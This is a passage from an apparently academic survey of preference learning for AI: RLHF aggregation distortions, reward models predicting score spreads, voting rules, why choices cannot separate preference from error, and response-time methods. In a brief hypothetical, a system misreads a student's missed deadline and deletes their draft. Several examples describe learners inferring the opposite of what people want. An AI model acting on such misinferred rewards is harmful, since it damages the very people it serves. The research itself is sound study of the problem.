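| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

In practice, developers limit how far the trained model can move from the original, and this can make RLHF much worse. Suppose most users love reply C, but the original model almost never writes it, so the trained model cannot produce it often either. That leaves A, which most users like a little, and B, which only a tiny minority likes. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the reward model scores A and B by how often they beat C. Both usually lose, but B can win slightly more often because its few supporters choose it reliably. The system then learns to produce B. In such cases, distortion can grow exponentially with β.

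The table and this example describe worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not show that ordinary data come close to them. The results also apply to public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, which combine the votes of many users with the same formula. A model could rank first and still be less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked model.

### Predicting how opinions are spread

One response is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which some annotators had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. They then tried the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range of scores did so 13% of the time when each reply was judged by the bottom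 1% of its range. Its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the same idea to find replies that divide annotators. They gave each reward model one pair on which annotators strongly disagreed and one on which they did not, and measured how often it identified the divisive pair. Standard Bradley–Terry models were right 44% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing. A model that predicted an average and a spread was right 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which reply annotators chose about as well as the standard models did.

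AI judges have the same weakness as standard reward models. In the same study, an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and in 73% of those on which they agreed. A chatbot that asks what an ambiguous request means can therefore lose to one that guesses, even if many users would rather it asked.

A predicted spread of scores does not show what caused the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately treat a population with different tastes and one person with fluctuating judgement as the same kind of hidden context. A developer should probably offer the population a choice of replies, but a choice may not help the inconsistent person. Judging replies by their lowest predicted scores also gives a near-veto to whoever likes a reply least, which suits a question about dangerous chemicals better than one about the length of a summary.

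### Modelling groups and individuals

Developers can instead fit a separate reward model for each group of users. This would help the assistant in the Pell Grant example if it knew which students came from low-income families. It works less well when group membership is a poor guide to what people want, as country is a poor guide to how patient someone is. Xu and Jurgens report that moral values predict what people find offensive better than geography or culture does, and that adding demographic details to a model sometimes improves its predictions very little. A system that assumes every Brazilian user wants the average Brazilian's reply would ignore differences among Brazilians, just as a single model for everyone ignores differences among all users.

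Personalisation avoids that mistake but needs much more data from each person. The median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons. Suppose each comparison offers a longer and a shorter reply, and Karim has no preference about length. There is still about a one-in-six chance that he would choose the longer reply, or the shorter one, at least 13 times, and a personalised model might learn a preference he doesn't have. With 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, a split at least as uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

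Two techniques reduce the amount of data needed. Partial pooling starts from what people in general prefer and moves towards an individual's answers as they accumulate, so 19 comparisons would shift the estimate of Karim's preferences only a little. Xu and Jurgens found that it often gives the best balance between flexibility and reliability. The second technique learns a short list of numbers to describe each annotator. People with similar answers get similar numbers, so one person's choices help predict another's.

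Developers who want a single system for everyone can also benefit from knowing who gave each answer. Shirali and colleagues showed that two answers from the same person are enough for an approximate correction to direct preference optimisation (DPO). An exact correction needs much more data. It requires an answer from every type of user on every pair, and can use only the pairs on which all the types agree. To use the other pairs, the developer has to train a reward model for each type and average their scores, which requires more training and storage.

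### Choosing a voting rule

Pooling amounts to a voting rule, so a developer can choose a better rule. Gölz and colleagues recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. They proved that this method achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per person, even under the limits on training that can make RLHF fail badly. The method also does not depend on how often each pair appears in the data, as long as every pair appears often enough to estimate its result.

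The guarantee is still weak when β is high, because the method uses only which option wins each comparison. With the ten people at β = 1, it would choose A, just as RLHF does. It avoids the distortions that a reward model adds, but it cannot recover how strongly the three people feel.

Another option is to choose the reply that is best for whoever is worst off. This might protect minorities, but it requires knowing each person's level of utility, and choices reveal only differences in utility between replies. Adding 100 to all of Ruth's utilities would change none of her choices, but she might no longer be the worst-off person. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, only weighted sums of people's utilities avoid this problem. Equal weights give the average, and any other weights would need a justification.

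### Where a single standard is better

Some disagreements are about facts, and the developer should try to find out who is right. In one HelpSteer2 pair, a user asked about an algorithm in number theory, and one reply offered the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers but does not solve the user's problem. An annotator who prefers that reply because it sounds confident has not revealed a value that the system should respect. Errors in a reply seemed to contribute to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. PRISM participants broadly agreed that facts matter. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful replies at between 86 and 89 on average. They rated the importance of a model sharing their values at 54 on average, and opinions varied widely.

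A majority vote can give the wrong answer to a factual question when experts are outnumbered. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene introduced a method that estimates both the correct answers and each annotator's accuracy. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time says a reply contains an error, while two other annotators, each right 60% of the time, say it does not. If they judge independently and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the expert's judgment favors an error by 9 to 1, and the other two judgments together favor no error by 2.25 to 1. Dividing 9 by 2.25 gives odds of 4 to 1 that the reply contains an error.

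A single standard can also be justified when nobody is mistaken. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a shared policy may be preferable on safety, where one user's preference can put other people at risk. That policy does not have to follow public preferences. In 2017 a German government commission proposed that self-driving cars should never choose between potential victims by age, although sparing the young was one of the strongest preferences expressed on the Moral Machine website.

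Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every question has one right answer, so applying it to questions of taste would do harm. If three annotators in ten consistently preferred short replies, the method would estimate that they were usually wrong, and the more consistent they were, the less weight it would give their answers.

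## Why choices alone cannot separate preference from error

Methods that correct for error rest on assumptions, such as that every question has one right answer or that a fixed share of labels are flipped. Even unlimited data on people's choices would not make such assumptions unnecessary. One result from economics and another from AI research show that preferences are not identified from choices alone, which means that no number of choices would single out one answer.

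### What a 60% choice rate shows

Suppose Ruth compares replies A and B thousands of times and picks A 60% of the time. In a random utility model, her utility for A minus her utility for B varies from one occasion to the next, and she picks A whenever the difference is positive. The average difference counts as her preference, and departures from it count as noise. At least two distributions of the difference fit her choices exactly.

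| Noise | On 60% of occasions | On 40% of occasions | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | A is ahead by 1 | B is ahead by 1 | A is ahead by 0.2 |
| Lopsided | A is ahead by 1 | B is ahead by 3 | B is ahead by 0.6 |

With lopsided noise, A usually suits her slightly better, but on the other occasions it bothers her a lot. Her choices show only which reply was ahead each time, not by how much. Asking her another thousand times would measure the 60% more precisely but would not help decide between the two explanations. Even if she chose A 99% of the time, B could still be better on average. If A were ahead by 1 on those occasions and B by 200 on the rest, B would be ahead by about 1 overall.

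Alós-Ferrer and colleagues state the general result that, without an assumption about how the noise is distributed, choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options. They do not present this as new, because specialists already knew it but rarely said so. Their definition excludes distributions with gaps, such as the two in the table, but spreading a little probability across the gaps would fill them without changing the conclusion.

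The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models avoid the problem by assuming that noise is symmetric, so an error of a given size is equally likely to favour either option. Under that assumption, the option a person chooses more than half the time has the higher average utility. But ordinary variation in how cautious a person is can break the symmetry. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of $20. The utility of m dollars is m^α, where a low α makes the person cautious, and α is equally likely to take any value from 0.4 to 1.4. The person takes the dollar whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. The dollar's utility exceeds the gamble's by at most 0.83, but the gamble's can exceed the dollar's by as much as 2.31. On average the gamble's utility is higher by 0.05, so an analyst who assumed symmetry would wrongly conclude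 that the person prefers the dollar.

### Is the average the preference?

That verdict depends on treating the average as what the person really prefers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues do so because the average difference in their model equals the difference between the underlying utilities, and they see no obvious reason to care about any other summary of the distribution. Using the average makes sense if Ruth's utilities are fixed and she perceives them with errors that average zero.

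It makes less sense if Ruth's tastes really change, because then none of her choices in the lopsided row of the table were mistakes. Compared with always getting B over ten occasions, always getting A would leave her 6 units worse off, but getting whichever reply she wanted at the time would leave her 6 units better off. If a system could ask her each time which reply she wanted, it would not need to know her average.

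A system that must settle on one reply has to compare how much she cares on different occasions, but choices do not provide a common scale for this. In the gamble example, dividing all of a day's utilities by that day's α would not change any choice, and the usual formula for risk aversion includes this division. But it changes the average from 0.05 in favour of the gamble to 0.25 in favour of the dollar.

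Ruth's preference could instead mean whatever she chooses more often. Choosing A 60% of the time would then mean she prefers A, but this definition would ignore how strongly she feels. It would also make it impossible for anyone to choose wrongly most of the time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette, and under this definition that person prefers to smoke.

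### Any reward fits any behaviour

Random utility models at least assume that people pick whatever has the higher utility at that moment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and ask what a learner could infer about someone who might be irrational in any way at all. They use three concepts:

- **Policy:** what the person does in every possible situation.
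- **Reward function:** a number from −1 to 1 for each action in each situation, which represents what the person wants.
- **Planner:** whatever turns the reward function into a policy, including all the person's skills, biases and mistakes.

A planner and a reward function together explain a person if the planner, given that reward function, produces the person's policy. Armstrong and Mindermann make the task as easy as they can by assuming the learner already knows the whole policy. The learner can therefore predict everything the person will do, and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

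"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function can be made to fit any policy. The proof relies on the planner, which is the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. For any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is, so the learner can combine that planner with any reward function. For example, a person who smokes may want to smoke and be good at getting what they want, or may want never to smoke and be very bad at getting what they want. Observing more of their behaviour cannot show which explanation is right, because all of them predict the same behaviour in every situation.

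Acting cautiously does not guarantee a good result either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues about how far a system falls short of the best possible result. Whatever the system does, under at least one reward function its shortfall is at least half the largest shortfall possible for any behaviour and any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

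### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. They find that favouring the simplest theory does not lead to the sensible one, because the following rivals are also very simple.

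| Planner | Reward function | What a system serving this reward would do for the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the person's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, because nothing matters |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Keep the person smoking |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Stop the person from doing anything they would normally do |
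| The sensible planner, altered to treat every reward as its opposite | The sensible reward function with every sign swapped | Work against what the person wants |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the explanations in the top three rows degenerate. They are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any explanation of a policy also provides a program for it, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate explanation consists of that program and a few extra lines. If the policy takes a million symbols to write down, the explanation in which the person wants nothing might take a million and fifty.

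Even without this argument, simplicity cannot separate what a person wants from its exact opposite. The sign-swapped explanation is only a few symbols longer, because it reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse it back.

A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol. The results apply to languages in which basic operations, such as swapping a sign, take little code.

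Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify the exact size of every bias, such as why anchoring seems to affect the price of chocolate more than the price of wine, and settle questions about rationality on which cultures and individuals disagree. They offer this as a conjecture, and their argument for it is incomplete, because an explanation can contain a great deal of information and still be the shortest way to produce a policy. For example, the shortest program for all the moves of a chess engine is probably close to the engine's own code, which contains a scoring rule and a search procedure. If the same is true of people, the sensible explanation would be about as short as the degenerate ones, but the learner would still have no reason to pick it.

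*preferences as an instinctive stance*, an essay on Armstrong's argument, distinguishes attributing preferences to people in order to predict them from doing so in order to satisfy them. If two explanations predict a person equally well, either will do for prediction, but a system that tries to satisfy the person's preferences may do opposite things depending on which one it uses. This distinction is a reply to the objection that the argument proves too much because a physicist could also explain every event with empty laws and a starting state that lists the whole of history.

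### Random errors and patterned errors

A natural reply is that people are mostly rational and make some random errors. Armstrong answers with a simplified version of the experiment in which students thought about their social security numbers before pricing a keyboard. Suppose a person values the keyboard at $25 and makes random errors with a standard deviation of $5. If they first hear a number s, their answer becomes

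answer = ¾ × $25 + ¼ × s + random error

If the numbers average 50, the answers average $31.25. The table gives the average answer that three explanations predict for different numbers.

| Explanation | After hearing 10 | After hearing 50 | After hearing 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keyboard is worth $25 to the person, who makes random errors | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| It is worth $25, but the number also biases the answer | $21.25 | $31.25 | $41.25 |
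| It is worth more to the person after they hear a higher number | $21.25 | $31.25 | $41.25 |

The data soon rule out random error alone, although it is the simplest explanation. Over 100 answers, errors of this size should leave the average within about $1 of $25, not $6.25 above it. The other two explanations fit equally well however much data the learner collects. They are also equally complicated, because both need the same rule about the number, either as a bias in the planner or as a preference in the reward function.

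Averaging would remove the random errors but not the pattern, so the learner has to decide whether the pattern is a mistake.

The learner could penalise complicated preferences more heavily than complicated biases. It would then correctly treat the effect of a social security number on offers for a keyboard as a bias, but it would also mistake people's complicated tastes in food and music for biases. Almost everyone would call the number's effect a bias because the number has nothing to do with keyboards. Nobody would call it a bias if somebody offered more for a chocolate after tasting it, yet in both cases new information raised the price offered. People tell the cases apart by what they consider a good reason to pay more, and the prices alone do not contain that information.

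### Assumptions that people share

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree with each other. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some assumptions, not learned from observing behaviour, about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, would be sufficient to separate preference from error.

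Some weak assumptions help separate preference from error. If noise is symmetric, the learner can tell which option a person prefers from how often they choose it. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, the learner can reject the sign-swapped explanation, in which they want the opposite of what they choose. Rejecting degenerate explanations one by one works less well because close variants remain, such as the explanation that all but one of a person's actions are exactly what they want.

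People also do not always agree on which choices are errors. Most can agree that a social security number should not affect a price, but they may disagree about how much caution is too much. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about gambles where common choices conflict with expected utility theory. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

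### Inferring biases and preferences together

Evans and colleagues built a learner that assumes people make a few specific kinds of error. In their simulations, a person walks through a small town to find somewhere to eat. The person may be wrong about which places are open, may make random errors, and may be impatient. Impatience is modeled as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the utility of something d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures how impatient the person is.

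Hyperbolic discounting can make people abandon their plans. Suppose the discount rate k is 1, a doughnut is worth 4, and a meal at a vegetarian café three steps past the doughnut shop is worth 6. Ten steps before the shop, the doughnut counts for 4/11, or 0.36, and the meal for 6/14, or 0.43, so the person heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut counts for 4 and the meal for 6/4, or 1.5, so the person goes in.

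The learner uses the routes a person took to calculate the probability of each combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience and error rate. In one test, the person ate at a doughnut shop on two trips and at a café on one. On the café trip, the person took a long route that avoided passing a doughnut shop. A learner that ignored impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The learner that accounted for impatience assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café.

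Evans and colleagues showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the walker preferred the café. This is close to the learner's 59%, but such an even split mainly shows that the trips are ambiguous. People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. One group of 120 people had seen earlier trips to the café and were told that the walker knew the town. They rated temptation as the most plausible reason for stopping at the doughnut shop. People without that background more often suggested that the walker did not know about a closer shop or liked this one better.

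The method gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by allowing only a short list of biases, so it can't detect any that are missing from the list. The 59% figure also depends on how common the researchers assumed random errors to be.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner could infer the biases itself. They simulated 12 agents moving around small grids to collect rewards. One agent was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were the same agents with random errors added. The researchers modeled an agent's planning with a neural network, and trained the network and the estimated rewards together to reproduce the agent's moves.

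Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. That assumption alone does not rule out the sign-swapped explanation, so they added one of two further assumptions. One learner was given the true rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. Another was given none, but its planner was first trained to imitate an optimal agent. The table shows how much of the available reward a system would collect by planning with the rewards each learner inferred.

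| Learner | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes the agent is optimal | 67% |
| Assumes the agent is noisily rational | 80% |
| Learns the planner, with most rewards known | 90% |
| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86% |
| Learns the planner without either assumption | 3% |

The learner in the bottom row recovered almost nothing about the rewards, yet it predicted agents' moves better than the others did. On new grids it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64% for the learner that started from an optimal planner. Its score for recovering rewards was exactly 2.6% for each of the 12 agents, which suggests that the rewards it inferred did not depend on which agent it observed. This would be expected if the network had learned to ignore the rewards, like the planner in the first degenerate explanation. Predicting people's choices accurately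 therefore does not show that a learner has found out what they want.

Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about learning biases because neural networks planned poorly. For the optimal agent, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward and the networks about 87%, a loss that the researchers judged to outweigh the benefit of flexibility. Their figures support this judgment only when the exact planner's assumptions are nearly right. For the version of the optimal agent that made random errors, the exact planner recovered 9%. Its average over all 12 agents was 72%, well below both successful learning methods. All the agents were simulated, so the results do not show how well either approach would work with people.

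### When the model of the person is wrong

Even a slightly wrong model of a person can be too inaccurate for a practical system, which needs only approximate answers. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that attributes the missed deadline to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A system acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

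Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that even a tiny error in a model of human behavior can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. They imagine a person who matches the model almost perfectly but deviates from it at exactly the actions in the data. If actions vary continuously, like the pressure on a pedal, those actions are a negligible share of what the person might do, so the model can be wrong about everything the learner observes and still be almost right overall.

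Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and they also proved a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × difference between the real and assumed behaviour

Here c is a positive constant, and the difference is averaged over the situations the person encounters. Under this limit, improving the model reduces the worst possible error. The limit requires, roughly, that once an action becomes less likely as the reward for something rises, further increases in that reward never make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues expect this condition to hold for many natural biases, but they found a simple navigation task where it fails.

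Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was from how people steered. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, which misled a learner that assumed near-perfect play. The learner's estimates improved as the researchers mixed more real human behaviour into its model. But they could check those estimates because they knew where the pad was, and nobody knows in advance what a person wants. Their analysis also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

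In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic. They found that the standard models tolerate some errors, but that a slightly wrong assumption about how much a person discounts the future, or about what each action leads to, can make the inferred reward very wrong. They criticise Hong and colleagues for comparing reward functions number by number, since two functions with similar numbers can lead to very different behaviour.

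The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the effect of assuming a wrong discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. If a person has four possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.98, and the learner assumes 0.99, the formula gives an upper limit of 400 on the difference in behaviour, which is too high to guarantee anything useful.

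Several reward functions can fit the same behaviour even when the model of the person is right. Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard models, this ambiguity is harmless if the system uses the reward in the environment where it learned it, but may not be in a different one. For example, someone who always drives along the coast may like the view or dislike traffic lights. The system can recommend the coast road today without knowing which, but once an inland road without lights opens, the best recommendation depends on the reason.

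A learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they could not properly assess a cheaper one. A robot that thinks the shopper compared the two products on their merits will infer a taste for flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot concludes that the best choice the person could have made is the worst, and infers the opposite of what they want.

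Biases can even help a learner that models them correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behaviour doesn't show which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

Most of this work assumes that people keep making mistakes in the same way, but people improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning how to get what they want. It assumes either that the person's average shortfall from the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, or that their behaviour approaches the noisily rational model. Under these assumptions, it proves guarantees for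 some methods of inferring preferences and shows that no guarantee is possible for others.

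## Repeated questions, response times and reasons as further evidence

A system that learns only from people's choices needs assumptions to separate preference from error. Developers can replace some of these assumptions with evidence by asking people the same question again, recording how long each answer takes, or asking why they chose as they did.

### Asking the same people again

Suppose 100 annotators compare replies A and B once, and 60 pick A. Perhaps 60 people always prefer A and 40 always prefer B, or perhaps all 100 waver and each picks A 60% of the time. Asking everyone again would settle the matter. If their preferences are fixed, nobody will change their answer, whereas if they all waver, about 48 of them will. For anything in between, the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between people is

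lasting share = 1 − d / (2m(1 − m))

where m is the share of answers for A and d is the share of people whose two answers differ. If 20 of the 100 change their answer, the lasting share is 1 − 0.2 / 0.48, or 58%. The formula assumes that people answer afresh each time. Anyone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will make the differences between people look more lasting than they are.

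Ratings allow a finer division. Generalisability theory, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) outlines for tests of people's skills, splits each score into one part for every source of variation and every combination of sources. If several annotators rate the same items on several occasions, the split is

rating = overall average + annotator + item + occasion + annotator × item + annotator × occasion + item × occasion + remainder

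The annotator part corresponds to level noise, and the annotator × item part to stable pattern noise. The annotator × occasion part covers shifts across one person's ratings, such as Ruth rating everything higher on Monday because she is in a good mood. The item × occasion part covers changes that affect everyone's view of one reply, such as news that makes it out of date. The remainder includes slips and passing reactions to a single reply.

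When people rate each response only once, some sources of variation in their ratings can't be separated. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) analyses how three annotators rated the emojis that language models chose for 290 items. Differences in how high the annotators rated overall made up 29.1% of the variance from random sources, and their differing reactions to particular items made up 22.9%. Another 32.6% was unexplained. It could reflect passing moods or lasting opinions about one model's emojis for one sentence, and only repeated ratings could show which.

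In *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026), ten people looked at 1,800 scenes and chose which of five actions they would want a robot to take, selecting more than one if they liked several equally. Twenty of the scenes appeared twice, without any sign that they were repeats. The data therefore cover several annotators, items and occasions, but Zhang and colleagues did not separate the variation due to each. They used each person's agreement with their own earlier answers as a measure of reliability, and gave less reliable people less weight when scoring AI models. Twenty scenes are too few to measure this precisely, since someone who repeats 80% of their choices in the long run could easily score 70% or 90%. The weighting also counts every changed answer against the person, even if they had thought again and found a better one.

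In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI replies on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again with the replies in reverse order. Each repeat rating was within one point of the original, though two random ratings would be that close 52% of the time. Different annotators agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning, scoring 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Much of their disagreement may therefore reflect lasting differences in how they understood "similar".

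Repeated ratings cannot show whether a different answer is a slip or a change of mind. Suppose Ruth rates a reply 70, 50, 70 and 50 on four occasions, and Karim rates it 70, 70, 50 and 50. Both average 60 with the same variance, so the method assigns them the same occasion noise, although Karim may have changed his mind once and Ruth seems to waver. Looking at the order of the ratings helps, but a lasting drop could also come from boredom with the task. And if one rating out of ten is different, the ratings do not show whether it was a misplaced click or an opinion the person sincerely held that day, or whether the person would withdraw it.

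### Why slow answers are informative

People take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite experiments that found this when people judged which of two numbers was larger, picked their favourite colours, and chose between gambles or between earlier and later payments. People therefore spend the most time on the choices where they have least to lose, probably because a small difference in value takes longer to detect than a large one.

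Response times therefore give some information about the size of a preference. In the earlier example of lopsided noise, Ruth picked A more often, but when she picked B, she preferred it by a larger margin. If larger margins lead to quicker answers, she will be noticeably faster when she picks B.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turned this idea into a criterion that needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. Let x be the option the person picks more often, p the share of occasions on which they pick it, and y the other option. F(x)(t) is the share of the choices of x that take no longer than t seconds. The average utility of x is at least as high as that of y if

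F(y)(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · F(x)(t) at every time t

After multiplying both sides by 1 − p, the inequality means that, for any time limit, the person picks x within the limit at least as often as y. The table shows 100 of Ruth's choices, with two possible patterns for the 40 times she picks B.

| Time limit | Choices of A | Choices of B, if these are slow | Choices of B, if these are quick |
|---|---|---|---|
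| 3 seconds | 10 | 4 | 25 |
| 6 seconds | 35 | 15 | 38 |
| 12 seconds | 55 | 30 | 40 |
| None | 60 | 40 | 40 |

If her choices of B are slow, A is ahead in every row, so the criterion holds. If they are quick, B is ahead at 3 and 6 seconds, so the criterion fails.

To see why this works, suppose Ruth answers within 3 seconds only when one reply is ahead by at least 4 units of utility. If her choices of B are slow, the top row then shows that A led by at least 4 units 10 times, and B only 4 times. Each time limit corresponds to a minimum lead. If A reaches every minimum lead at least as often as B does, A's leads must add up to at least as much as B's. The analyst only needs to know that larger leads produce faster answers, not which lead goes with which time.

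When the criterion fails, the analyst can conclude nothing. The analyst can never use it to conclude that someone prefers the option they pick less often, because that option is always behind once responses of every length are counted. In the lopsided example, an analyst using the criterion would not wrongly conclude that Ruth prefers A, but would not learn that she prefers B either. The criterion is also stricter when the two options are chosen about equally often. At p = 90%, p / (1 − p) is 9, so choices of y can be much quicker than choices of x, but near 50% they have to be slower throughout.

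Analysts who already assume symmetric noise, as the Bradley–Terry model does, can use response times to compare options that a person never saw together. Suppose Ruth picks C over A 60% of the time and C over B 80% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed that, for each pair, the analyst should look at the response times for her choices of C and find the percentile given by (1 − p) / p, where p is the share of the time she picks C. This is the 67th percentile against A and the 25th against B. With symmetric noise, C's lead at that percentile is exactly twice its average lead. If the response time at that percentile is longer against A than against B, C's average lead over A must be smaller, so Ruth prefers A to B.

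### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists have used since the 1970s, describes how a single decision could produce both a choice and a response time. Applied to Ruth, it works as follows:

1. She starts with a tally of evidence at zero.
2. As she compares the replies, the tally drifts towards A at a rate v, the utility of A minus the utility of B. If B has the higher utility, v is negative and the tally drifts towards B. Random fluctuations also push it up and down.
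3. She picks A if the tally reaches a threshold b, or B if it reaches −b first.
4. Her response time is the time the tally takes to reach either threshold.

A higher threshold means a more cautious person, who waits for more evidence. The model gives two formulas:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average time = b × (P(A) − P(B)) / v

When v is zero, the average time is b². Anyone who ignores response times can use only the formula for P(A), which is the Bradley–Terry model with β, the reliability of choices, equal to 2b. In this model, people choose more reliably when they are more cautious.

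Response times can separate a weak preference from an unreliable one, which choices alone could not do. Suppose Ruth has drift v = 0.5 and threshold b = 2, while Karim has v = 1 and b = 1. Both pick A 88% of the time, but Ruth takes four times as long on average. If the random fluctuations are equally large for both, a developer with their response times could work out that Karim has the stronger preference and Ruth is the more careful judge. The developer needs that assumption because Ruth's choices and times would stay the same if her drift, threshold and fluctuations all doubled. The model therefore measures the strength of her preference only relative to the noise in her thinking.

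### Learning more from each comparison

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, used this model to train reward models on fewer comparisons. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, and the threshold is 1, then

v = average choice / average time

Developers rarely see the same pair often enough to calculate these averages. Sawarni and colleagues therefore fit separate rough models of rewards and response times, then combine them in a training objective designed so that small errors in these models have a much smaller effect on the final result.

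The table applies their formulas to a single pair with a threshold of 1. The last column shows how many choices without response times are needed to estimate the utility difference as precisely as one choice with its response time.

| Utility difference | Chance of choosing A | Average time | Choices needed without times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 6.8 |
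| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 186 |

When people almost always choose one reply over another, their choices reveal little about how strongly they prefer it, but their response times still help, because people answer faster when their preference is stronger. Sawarni and colleagues proved that, when rewards are a weighted sum of features, a learner's error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards if it uses choices alone, but only polynomially if it also uses response times. Response times add almost nothing for close comparisons, where the learner is least sure which reply is better. The researchers' method also did better than learning from just choices in tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images. It assumes everyone shares one reward function.

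*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that a faster answer indicates a stronger preference when the same annotator gave both answers. The method ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger utility differences for the faster ones. In simulations, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data.

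When Kaufmann and colleagues applied the method to real response times, from MultiPref's comparisons of AI replies, they found that time was not a useful sign of how strong a preference was. The annotators had also rated the strength of each preference, judged separate qualities and given justifications, so the recorded times covered much more than the choice. Agreement among the four annotators of each pair was a better signal, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. But agreement measures how many people prefer a reply, which can differ from how strongly they prefer it.

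### Average preferences from anonymous answers

Response times could also help when annotators disagree. In the earlier example of ten people, A narrowly won at β = 1 although the three who preferred B felt much more strongly than the other seven. In the drift-diffusion model, the three would answer in less than half the time the seven took, so response times would reveal the difference in strength of feeling, which a count of choices doesn't measure.

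In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) developed a method for recovering the average preference from anonymous annotators who each choose only once. It first estimates the threshold from the share of very quick answers, since a higher threshold makes them rarer. It then averages the choices, counting A as positive and B as negative and giving each choice a weight that depends on its response time. With enough data, this average approaches the true average difference in utility. The method would therefore avoid the loss of average utility that Gölz and colleagues proved unavoidable when each person supplies one choice and nothing else.

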